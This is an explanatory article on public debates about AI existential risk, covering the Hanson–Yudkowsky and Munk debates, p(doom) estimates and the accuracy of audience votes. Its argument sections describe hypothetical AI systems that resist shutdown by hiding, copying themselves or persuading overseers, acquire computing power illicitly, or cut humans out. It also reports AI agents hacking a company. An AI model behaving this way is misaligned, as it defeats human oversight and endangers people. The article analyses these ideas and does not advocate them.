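# Staged public debates on whether AI threatens humanity

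## How public debates about AI risk work

Public debates about AI risk are staged arguments, before an audience, over whether advanced artificial intelligence poses an *existential risk*, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Speakers have held them since at least 2011, in concert halls, at universities and on podcasts. *Proponents* argue that the risk is serious, while *skeptics* argue that it is negligible, remote or manageable. Some skeptics are also *accelerationists*, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible.

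Many speakers put their view as a single number, *p(doom)*, their stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The highest estimate in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is 99.99 percent, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest is from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, says 10 to 20 percent and adds that any such figure is a wild guess. Part of the spread comes from different definitions. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose using "existential risk" mainly for extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, also count a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, though not one in which AI merely governs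 them. So two speakers who give estimates of 5 and 30 percent may disagree about what will happen, or only about what counts as doom.

### Three kinds of event

In an *Oxford-style debate*, two sides argue for and against a *resolution*, also called a motion, which the audience votes to accept or reject. *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?*, a guide from the American debate series Open to Debate, describes a typical procedure. The moderator reads out the motion, the audience votes, and the moderator withholds the result. The debaters take turns giving prepared openings, argue with each other directly, answer audience questions, and give closing statements of two minutes each. The audience then votes again, and the side with the greater percentage change between the two votes wins.

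A side can therefore win with a minority of the room. The result depends on the *swing*, which is the share supporting the resolution after the debate minus the share supporting it before. At one debate in the series, on whether globalization had undermined America's working class, opposition rose from 45 to 61 percent of the live audience. Open to Debate concluded that 16 percent of the audience had changed their minds, but 16 points is only the *net change*, the difference between the two totals. The *gross change* counts everyone who switched, in either direction, and can be far larger. If 20 people in a hall of 100 stop supporting the resolution and 18 others start supporting it, the net change is 2 and the gross change is 38.

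The counting rules also affect the result. The Soho Forum, another debate series, offers "undecided" as a third answer and counts only people who vote both times, according to *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*. Epstein concedes that voters can game the system. Someone with a firm opinion could, for example, hide it in the first vote. A writer at the economics site Econlib points out that a side nobody agrees with at the start cannot lose on swing.

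Bard College's *Public Debate Guide* sorts resolutions into those of fact (is this true?), value (which of two goods should we prefer?) and policy (what should we do?). The 2023 Munk Debate, the best-known Oxford-style debate on AI risk, had a resolution of fact. Whether governments should pause AI development is a question of policy, and people who agree about the facts can still disagree about it.

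Moderated podcast debates have no audience vote and often no formal resolution to debate. A host guides a discussion between two guests, sometimes for hours, which gives them time to return to a point that one of them dodged. The only evidence of audience opinion is view counts and comments, which come from people who chose to listen.

At the third kind of event, a talk or conversation with a survey, the organizers give the audience a questionnaire. The questions can cover how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it might come and what governments should do about it, so the answers can show shifts that a yes-or-no vote would miss. The organizers can measure change only if the same people answer before and after the event.

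A useful test for all three is whether the speakers reached a *crux*, a belief their disagreement depends on. *Crux*, an entry by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm on the web forum LessWrong, defines it as a belief that a person could not drop without substantially changing their mind about the conclusion. For example, a skeptic might think AI is safe because people can always switch it off. That belief is a crux if dropping it would substantially change the skeptic's mind about whether AI is safe.

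- Evidence that a capable system could copy itself elsewhere before anyone reached the switch meets the crux.
- Evidence that AI will soon be very capable misses it, because the skeptic can accept all of it and still trust the switch.

### The case for existential risk in four steps

There is more than one argument that AI could end in catastrophe. People might use it to make biological weapons. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an open takeover by AI with a slow build-up of smaller harms, which weaken society until some shock brings it down. Most of the staged debates, though, are about a system that pursues goals of its own, and the argument for that danger has four steps:

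1. AI becomes superhuman.
2. Its goals may not be ours.
3. It can act on them despite us.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

The first step in the argument is a forecast that AI will reach *superintelligence*, meaning it will be much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. The route proponents mention most is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI does the research that improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. Cappelen and colleagues think the argument can work without superintelligence, since millions of human-level AIs in charge of the economy and weapons might be enough to threaten humanity.

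A typical skeptic denies that current methods lead anywhere near this point. They may argue that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities rather than a single quantity that can keep growing, or that language models will never learn to plan. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about "AGI", defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27 percent thought that existing methods could produce it. These answers are a poor guide to current opinion because only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and they did so before the "breathtaking leaps" in autonomy, hacking and AI research that Axios described in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* in September 2026.

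A capable AI system does harm only if it also aims at something people don't want. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and proponents expect it to be hard. Small failures are easy to find. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a skeptical paper, recounts several. Researchers rewarded one agent for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, started collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

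Greater intelligence would not necessarily give a system better goals, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting grains of sand. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, as a footnote in the paper makes clear, and includes no estimate of likelihood. A skeptic can accept it and still deny step two, because companies train systems on human language and human feedback rather than drawing goals at random from the space of possible minds.

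Thorstad argues roughly this way and tested the argument on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best. Thorstad asked whether, given the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, it would infect every living human with tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system can know the right answer without caring about it, which is the possibility that orthogonality leaves open. Thorstad also grants that a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to tell them.

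Step three requires a reason for a system with odd goals to resist its makers. Proponents cite *instrumental convergence*, the idea that most goals give an agent reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost anything else. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) repeats the stock example that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A system much smarter than its overseers might foresee an attempt to switch it off, then hide, copy itself, or talk them out of it. Skeptics tend to reply that AI is a tool, or that someone can always pull the plug. In Field's survey, 37 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35 percent that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems cannot make humanity lose control, which supports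 the skeptics as far as those systems go. Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

Instrumental convergence is no more a forecast than orthogonality is. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help with many goals.
- Many agents will pursue power.
- Many agents will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses out.

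The argument for catastrophe needs to show that an AI would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but its usual defenses establish only that power would help the AI achieve its goals. Money would help with most of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because other things matter too.

Tarsney is more favorable to the thesis. Using a formal model of agents with randomly generated goals, Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful by default. Tarsney also finds many situations in which nobody could rank an agent's options by power without already knowing its goals, and in those cases the thesis predicts nothing. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, so it applies most strongly to the kind of system whose existence skeptics of step one doubt.

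A capable, misaligned AI does no lasting harm if people notice early enough and halt the work, but proponents doubt that they will. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to a ban. There is no global agreement that the danger exists, every government and company has strong reasons to keep building, and all of them are in a race, so if one stops alone, its rivals will still create the risk. Skeptics expect smaller accidents to come first and people to react to them. Swoboda and colleagues count a "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument among the three most popular objections to existential risk in the media. Both sides can cite precedents. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and keep getting bigger.

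A skeptic needs only one of the four steps to fail. A proponent needs all of them to hold, and may still end up with an alarming number. Cappelen and colleagues show why with four safeguards that roughly mirror the steps: a technical ceiling on AI, a ban, alignment, and oversight good enough to detect and disable a dangerous system. If *s* is the chance that a safeguard holds, given that the earlier ones have failed, then

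P(doom) = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × (1 − *s*₃) × (1 − *s*₄)

Someone who gives every safeguard a 50 percent chance of working gets a p(doom) of 6.25 percent. At 10 percent each, the result is about 66 percent, and at 90 percent each, it is 0.01 percent. The inputs are guesses, so the formula can't establish the actual risk, but it does show how much a debate can change someone's estimate. If a skeptic persuades the first person that alignment is 90 percent likely to work instead of 50, that person's p(doom) falls to 1.25 percent. A single good argument has then cut the estimate to a fifth, though it is still a higher chance of extinction than most people would accept from a new technology.

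### Three kinds of skeptic

Some skeptics doubt that AI will become very powerful, so they reject the first step of the argument and usually have little interest in the rest. Others accept that it may, but expect engineers to align it, operators to contain it, or governments to step in. In Field's survey, respondents who saw AI as a tool also tended to think that the off switch works and that people overstate the risks, and they knew less of the safety literature. Of all the experts surveyed, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Unfamiliarity with the literature may make people skeptical, but the causation could as easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the risks.

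The third kind thinks that the topic distracts from present harms such as misinformation, biased software and loss of privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru is a prominent example, and versions of the view appear in Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, and in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026). As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms by feeding hype and investment, putting technology executives at the center of policy and turning lawmakers toward the future. They find the causal claim about investment weak, because the success of ChatGPT explains the rise in both investment and worry equally well. More investment could also pay for work on both extinction risk and present harms.

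The argument that AI extinction risk distracts from present harms does not address the central question when the resolution is one of fact, because the harm a biased hiring program does today has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill anyone later. It may be central when the resolution is about policy, since money and attention are limited. Speakers often mix factual arguments with arguments about priorities. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, calls the destruction of humanity by AI very unlikely, doubts that a superintelligence would be indifferent to human values, and adds that the subject takes attention from more important things.

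### The cases, and the surge of September 2026

The main cases, in order of date:

- 2011: the economist Robin Hanson against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, at the trading firm Jane Street
- 2023: the Munk Debate, Oxford-style, with a vote
- 2023 to 2024: podcast debates between proponents and accelerationists
- From 2024: *Doom Debates*, a podcast made for this dispute
- 2026: a survey at Harvard, alongside other audience votes
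- 2026: the blogger Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker, in letters instead of on a stage
- November 2026: Daniel Kokotajlo against Ege Erdil, both forecasters of AI progress, on odds and dates

By November 2026 the argument had reached a far larger public. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who was resigning from the AI company Anthropic and had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, wrote on X that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Two days later the post had over 150 million views, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). Earlier warnings had not spread like this, and journalists' explanations are guesses, though they are consistent with one another. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street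 Journal noted that Coxon had little to gain because he was leaving the industry. Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, then agreed in public and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Some months earlier hundreds of AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave people a concrete picture of AI out of control, and many were already uneasy about jobs and data centers. The size of Hubinger's estimate also added to the alarm. As Axios observed, a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand for deep uncertainty inside a laboratory, but almost nobody would board a plane on those odds. Critics gave familiar replies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the talk of extinction nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), and Forlini complained that Coxon had offered no proof and no plan.

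## Hanson against Yudkowsky at Jane Street, 2011

In 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, shared a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, which worked on making future AI safe. From June to December they argued there about how machines would overtake people. Thousands of readers followed the debate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. On June 29, 2011 they continued it in person at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with a full transcript of the live debate. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind.

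Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should be working on making it friendly. They disagreed most about how likely a single AI was to go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

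The Jane Street resolution addressed that scenario. It held that the first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. Neither could recall the exact wording when the moderator asked, so Yudkowsky suggested summarizing it as "highly centralized" against "highly decentralized." The audience voted on paper, and each man spoke for about five minutes. The two then spent most of the remaining time, about ninety minutes in all, arguing with each other and taking questions.

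### Yudkowsky's case: one project pulls ahead

Yudkowsky began with the intelligence explosion, an idea he credited to the mathematician I. J. Good. An intelligence explosion can happen even if technology in general isn't accelerating, as long as it keeps advancing until somebody builds an AI that is better than its makers at designing AI.

In the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky explained the effect by comparing it to a bond. If an investor spends the interest each year, the total return grows linearly, *y = mt*. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, it grows exponentially, *dy/dt = my*. Human researchers reinvest their discoveries in better instruments but not in their brains, which are much the same as those of the first farmers. An AI that rewrote its own code would improve the researcher as well as the tools.

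A second model shows how extreme the result can be. Suppose that chips get exponentially faster with the research time that goes into them, and that the researchers themselves run on those chips. The research time *y* that they have put in then follows

dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

and reaches infinity at the finite date *C*. Yudkowsky did not expect a literal infinity. He thought that a process feeding back into itself this way would either fizzle out or explode, because steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Hanson found the math unpersuasive. Anyone who picks two things that speed each other up and leaves out everything that slows them down can get a curve like this, he wrote, while real growth usually involves dozens of factors and several such loops, and still adds up to a steady exponential rate.

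Yudkowsky argued from biology that a small change to a mind can have enormous effects. Humans and chimpanzees split about five million years ago. They share about 95 percent of their DNA and nearly all the same brain areas, though some of ours are larger. Yet chimpanzees do no science, and neither do groups of four, which together have about as much brain tissue as one human. Yudkowsky concluded that what matters most is the basic design of a mind, which both men called its *architecture*. He guessed that researchers were about ten major insights away from a working AI. At Jane Street he said that five million years was too short for evolution to make major changes to the brain. In 2008 he had been more careful, calling the comparison only a light suggestion because five million years is enough time for a good deal of complex adaptation.

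Yudkowsky's final step was to explain how a clever machine could become a dominant one. He pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team that combines published research with a few discoveries of its own. The AI would run on chips that cycle two billion times a second, compared with about two hundred for a neuron. It could experiment on its own thinking, keep whatever worked, absorb the internet, and buy or steal more computing power. Rival teams could make little use of the AI's discoveries, even if they heard about them, because they would still rely on human brains, which nobody can upgrade. To act in the physical world, the AI might work out how proteins fold, email a DNA sequence to a laboratory and receive custom proteins within seventy-two hours.

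### Hanson's case: innovation is shared

Hanson also expected an upheaval, but he thought it would be shared. His main evidence was economic history, in which he counted three jumps that each made growth a hundred or more times faster: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. From their timing he projected in 2008 that another jump was likely within a century or so. It would take a few years at most, after which the world economy would double every week to every month.

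Each jump also spread its gains more widely than the one before. Early humans displaced their rivals completely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through neighbors copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh had an early lead in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world, because it needed trading partners and other places could copy it. Hanson attributed the trend mainly to information leaking more easily.

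Three events are a small sample, and Hanson called them a useful but weak guide. In 2008 he estimated a 25% to 50% chance that the pattern would not continue. Yudkowsky objected that human brains had produced all the recent growth, so nobody should extend the trend past the point where something faster replaces them. That is a good objection, but his own preferred precedents, the origin of life and the origin of human intelligence, are an even smaller sample.

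Hanson also argued from how people invent things. In one post he asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results secret, and plans to emerge only when it can take over the world. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson attributed this to the thousands of small insights that good tools require, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's cycle of improvement was too weak, because better software did not improve the team's brains.

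Hanson applied the same reasoning to minds. He thought a mind is powerful mostly because of its content, the huge stock of facts, habits and strategies it has picked up. He compared a mind to New York. Someone could lay out a better-planned city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York is good for the thousands of particular things people do in it. An AI that started out knowing almost nothing would be far behind the rest of the world, however elegant its design.

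### The crux: would the gains be local and sudden?

Hanson had identified the point of disagreement in 2008 as "locality". One team can get far ahead if a mind's power comes from a few deep insights, which that team can find first, but not if the power comes from a vast number of small improvements, which spread between teams.

Hanson said that a machine built in a basement would need many insights to beat the rest of the world, and Yudkowsky answered that one or two might be enough. Hanson asked how a single insight could do that for a box that hardly knows anything. Yudkowsky replied that humans had beaten every other species. Hanson accepted the example but thought that humans had won by using language to accumulate culture, and he asked how many more tricks of that size remained to be found, which neither man could know.

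In 2008, Hanson had calculated that twenty insights that each doubled an AI's power would multiply it by about a million. He considered this nowhere near enough, since he thought a takeover required growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that an AI past the critical point would need only two to six orders of magnitude to reach advanced nanotechnology, and that further growth would follow. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, so Hanson's twenty insights would have been enough to reach the stage Yudkowsky cared about. Part of the dispute was therefore about how much the AI's power had to grow.

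They also discussed a test case for the value of content. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat had written Eurisko, a program that could modify itself but soon stopped improving. Lenat concluded that it knew too little and began Cyc, a project to give a computer a large store of knowledge. Hanson agreed with the diagnosis. Yudkowsky pointed out that Lenat had worked on Cyc for fifteen years and it had still not taken off. Hanson replied only that it might not know enough yet. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument here, because Hanson did not say how much knowledge would be enough.

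The debate was most productive when Hanson described a version of the danger that he found plausible. In *whole-brain emulation*, engineers would scan a human brain and run it as a computer model. The model would do nothing useful until it was right, and then it would work as well as a person. If computers were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies at once and gain a huge lead. Yudkowsky suggested that AI might have the same kind of threshold, since dialing 90 percent of his phone number correctly does not get you 90 percent of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson doubted it. He thought that chimpanzees fell short of humans mainly in social skills, so they were poor evidence of a threshold in intelligence. But his emulation example had shown that he would change his mind if there were a sharp threshold and one team reached it first.

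In response to a question from the audience, both men then agreed that, if everything else moves at the same speed, faster progress in AI makes a local lead more likely. They still disagreed about secrets. Hanson said that Silicon Valley firms accept leaks because they learn from other firms' leaks in return. Yudkowsky replied that the US National Security Agency manages to keep its secrets, and that his own institute was planning a basement with no windows.

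### The vote, and what was left open

Before the debate, 45 people supported the resolution and 40 opposed it. Afterwards, 32 supported it and 33 opposed it. Hanson, who opposed it, won on both the final totals and the change, since his side lost 7 votes and Yudkowsky's lost 13. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific, and its clearest result is that 20 fewer people took a side. Hanson did not think the win meant much. In an earlier debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he had gone from 10 votes to 20 while Caplan fell from 42 to 25, and he thought that contrarians usually win such contests. One listener, commenting in *hanson debating yudkowsky jun 2011* on the forum LessWrong, found Hanson "hugely more effective" and wondered if this was because he summarized his opponent's points before answering them.

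The speakers left the question of pace unclear. Hanson kept arguing against a takeover within weeks, although Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that a foom lasting two years would serve his argument equally well. Hanson had answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy would be difficult but hardly unheard of. Neither returned to this slower version at Jane Street, though Hanson would have found it harder to dismiss.

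A larger gap was that the resolution concerned who would gain from an intelligence explosion, not whether humanity would survive it. Yudkowsky raised survival only in his closing remarks, when he noted that people with biological brains might be left behind even if no single project dominated. In 2008, in posts included in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he had argued that many AIs without human values could agree to cut humans out. Hanson had replied that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those institutions by exterminating people. The audience at Jane Street never heard that argument developed, and Hanson's points about leaks, even if correct, did not rule out extinction.

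### The two positions since 2011

Yudkowsky's conclusion is now much starker. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that life on Earth will end if the big AI companies succeed, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*, describes roughly the first two thirds of the book as the story Yudkowsky's circle was already telling between 2005 and 2008. His remedy has changed more, since in 2008 he hoped a careful team would build a safe superintelligence and now he wants nobody to build one.

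Hanson has kept to the growth argument. In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* disputes, he wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition of about a decade within the next few centuries. After that, it might double every few months or faster, instead of every fifteen years. This is a gentler change than he projected in 2008.

AI has not developed as either man expected. Hanson thought that brain emulation would probably come first, and agreed with most older researchers that AI built directly was many decades away. Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks, the technology behind today's leading systems, and thought that researchers should understand intelligence before trying to build it. He has since conceded that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the view he had argued to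 Hanson implied. Each was half right about how AI would acquire knowledge. Language models gained much of their ability from human writing, which fits Hanson's claim that machines would have to inherit what is in our heads. But a general learning method absorbed this knowledge in bulk from the internet, as Yudkowsky had said an AI would, without people having to enter it fact by fact, as in Cyc.

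The speed of recent systems favors Yudkowsky. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. In *Noam Brown*, an interview with the OpenAI researcher, Patel (2026) equated their output with about 4,000 years of full-time human thought. But the agents' teamwork fits Yudkowsky's argument less well. At Jane Street he had stressed that separate minds combine poorly, since six billion people are not six billion times as smart as one. Brown agrees that a team of agents is less efficient than a single agent that holds all the context, but these agents combined well enough to solve the problem.

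The record so far favors Hanson on locality, the crux of the debate. Large companies build the leading systems, rivals often match them within months, and staff move between companies, as Jacob Coxon did between OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens once AI takes over the research, so years of shared progress before that point don't refute it. A lead of a few months matters little while people set the pace of research, but it could matter a great deal if AI did years of research in that time. Jane Street returned to the question with a panel planned for October 2026.

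## The 2023 Munk Debate: speakers, resolution and vote

On June 22, 2023, the Munk Debates brought four prominent AI researchers to Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto to argue over the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat." The 2011 Jane Street resolution had instead been about who would gain from an intelligence explosion. About two thirds of the audience agreed with the Munk resolution before the debate. Support was 3 percentage points lower afterwards, so the skeptics won. The drop is weak evidence that they persuaded anyone, mainly because the voting system broke down before the second vote.

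### Speakers and format

The Munk Debates are Oxford-style debates that the Aurea Foundation, a Canadian charity, has run since 2008, usually twice a year. Their chair, Rudyard Griffiths, moderated the 2023 debate on AI, which sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the resolution. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute. Tegmark, a physicist and machine-learning researcher at MIT, is president of the Future of Life Institute. That spring he and Elon Musk had led an open letter calling for a moratorium on large AI models, which the event listing mentioned (Munk Debates, *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Their opponents were Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who had written a popular book on AI. Bengio and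 LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, so listeners could not choose a side simply by deferring to the most eminent expert.

Each speaker gave a six-minute opening and a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements, according to Karl von Wendt's (2023) LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun*. The discussion allowed about ten minutes for each of the four speakers, whereas Hanson and Yudkowsky had shared roughly an hour and a half.

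Griffiths had hosted an earlier debate on the subject in February 2021, when Mitchell faced Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on the Munk Debates podcast. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) lists the episode as "The Rise of Thinking Machines." The resolution was that the pursuit of "true AI" is among the greatest existential risks people now face. According to the Computing Community Consortium, on whose council Mitchell sat, Russell argued that AI needs a new foundation, and that nobody knows how long building one will take or how much time is left. He gave the example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. A machine given a badly stated goal could likewise harm people by doing exactly what they asked.

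The description of the Munk Debates episode *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* also includes the skeptics' argument that machines are nowhere near matching the human ability to understand and generalize, and may never match it. Skeptics add that unfounded fears could delay research into how intelligence works.

"True AI" in the 2021 resolution meant a future machine, so arguing that such a machine was far away answered the resolution directly. By 2023 OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the new resolution was about "AI research and development". That work was already going on in thousands of laboratories and ranged from spam filters to superintelligence, so it was harder to know what a vote for the resolution meant.

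### What a vote for the resolution meant

Griffiths interviewed all four speakers before the debate for The Hub (2023), a Canadian publication where he is executive director. He told Mitchell that the organizers had chosen the word "existential" because it set a high bar. He took the word to mean either the end of human civilization or a setback from which civilization never returns to its earlier path of progress.

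The audience also heard a definition, but only after casting its first vote. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, Griffiths read out Nick Bostrom's definition after the rebuttals. It covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent destruction of that life's potential for a desirable future. The official event page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), mentions deepfakes, mass propaganda and concentrated economic power before loss of control. Someone could have voted yes at the start with propaganda in mind, then voted no after hearing Bostrom's definition, without changing any belief about AI.

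The speakers also used the word differently. In her interview, Mitchell described an existential risk as something that would essentially kill off all of humanity. Tegmark included a future in which people lose control of everything without any attack, because companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions outcompete those that don't. That future could qualify under Griffiths' definition, but it would qualify under Mitchell's only if people also died out.

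The resolution also did not include a probability. In the closing statements, Tegmark told the audience that any chance above zero was enough to vote yes. By that rule, even LeCun should have voted yes. He had compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million, as von Wendt recalls in the discussion under the post. Von Wendt recorded Tegmark's own estimate as more than 10 percent, which is at least ten million times as high. A more natural reading of "poses a threat" is that the chance is high enough to worry about, but each voter had to decide how high that was.

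Even attentive listeners could misunderstand the numbers. Von Wendt first wrote that Bengio put the existential risk at 10 to 50 percent. Bengio replied in a comment that the range was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, few of whom knew much about AI safety.

The resolution gave no date. Mitchell told Griffiths that nobody could say what AI would be like in 500 years, and on stage she confined her case to the foreseeable future. Tegmark said many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years. Bengio did not know when it would come, but he would have worried even if it were 20 years away, because societies take decades to respond to a danger, as they have with climate change. He also said GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself. Someone who agreed with Bengio could vote yes because research was heading toward something dangerous, or no because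 nothing built so far threatened human survival.

The speakers also disagreed about whether misuse counted. Asked by Griffiths for the one thing listeners should take away, Bengio said that once very powerful AI is easy to get, people with bad intentions or a poor understanding of it will almost certainly give it instructions that could lead to catastrophe. Misuse was therefore a main reason for him to support the resolution. Mitchell thought the bad-actor scenario was the other side's only plausible one, but she argued on stage that people's harmful use of a technology does not make research on it an existential threat, and that terrorists could attack with or without AI. LeCun accepted that misuse was a danger but expected the "good people" to have stronger AI because they were more numerous and better funded. Voters had no instruction on whether to count misuse.

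### The broken vote

Audience members cast the first vote by scanning a code with their phones, and 67 percent voted for the resolution and 33 percent against. Because these figures total 100 percent, anyone undecided either picked a side or wasn't counted. In answer to a second question, 92 percent said they might change their minds. Griffiths called that share extraordinary and possibly a record for the series.

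The voting application failed at the end of the debate. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, declared a provisional draw, and promised to email a ballot to every ticket buyer within 24 hours. Von Wendt, who sided with the proponents, used the video to count the raised hands of people sitting behind the stage and found a near tie. A tie across the whole hall would have meant a 17-point fall in support for the resolution. However, those seats held only a small part of the audience, and some people may not have raised a hand.

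Because the second vote was by email, it counted only people who opened the message and answered it, and they could first think the question over, read about the debate or argue with friends. If Munk Debates sent one ballot per purchase, someone who came on a friend's ticket could not vote the second time.

Two different results then circulated:

| Count | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| In the hall, before the debate | 67% | 33% |
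| Shown at the end of the video | 61% | 39% |
| Later result on the official page | 64% | 36% |

The 61 percent may have been an early count of the emailed ballots, or simply a mistake. It would have doubled the skeptics' margin.

Even the corrected figures were reported with two different margins. The official page now gives the swing as −3 percent, with a win for the "Con team." A reader who copied the updated results into the discussion of von Wendt's post recorded a 4 percent gain for the skeptics, and Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the week after the event, has the same number. Rounding could explain the difference, as the reader guessed. For example, if support fell from 67.4 to 63.6 percent, the rounded figures would be 67 and 64, which differ by 3 points, but the actual drop of 3.8 points would round to 4.

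It is also possible that somebody divided the 3-point change by the starting figure of 67 percent, which gives 4.5 percent. The journalist Matt Taibbi reported the result of the November 2022 Munk Debate this way. He was on the winning side of that debate, which was about whether to distrust mainstream media. Support for the resolution rose from 48 to 67 percent, and he gave the change as 39 percent, which is roughly 19 divided by 48 (Taibbi (2023), in *After Debate Loss Last Year, the Mainstream Press Hasn't Learned Much*).

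Munk Debates' *Mainstream Media Debate* (2022) gives the official swing as 19 points. For the AI debate, rounding is a better explanation for the 4 percent listed as the skeptics' gain, because 3 points would be a 9 percent increase on the 33 percent they started with.

### Could the change be noise?

Suppose that 1,000 people voted each time, and treat each group as an independent random sample from a larger pool of people who might have voted. Each percentage would then vary somewhat by luck. The *standard error* measures how much the difference between them typically varies for this reason:

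√(0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

A change of 3 points is only about 1.4 times the standard error. If opinion had not moved, chance alone would produce a change at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six.

Whether chance could explain the change depends on how many people voted, and von Wendt notes that the number who answered the email is unknown. The media debate in the same hall drew a crowd of 3,000, according to Munk Debates' *Be it Resolved, don’t trust mainstream media* (2022). With 3,000 votes each time, the standard error of the change would be 1.2 points, and chance would produce a change this large less than 2 percent of the time. With 3,000 votes in the hall and 300 by email, the standard error would be 2.9 points, about as large as the change.

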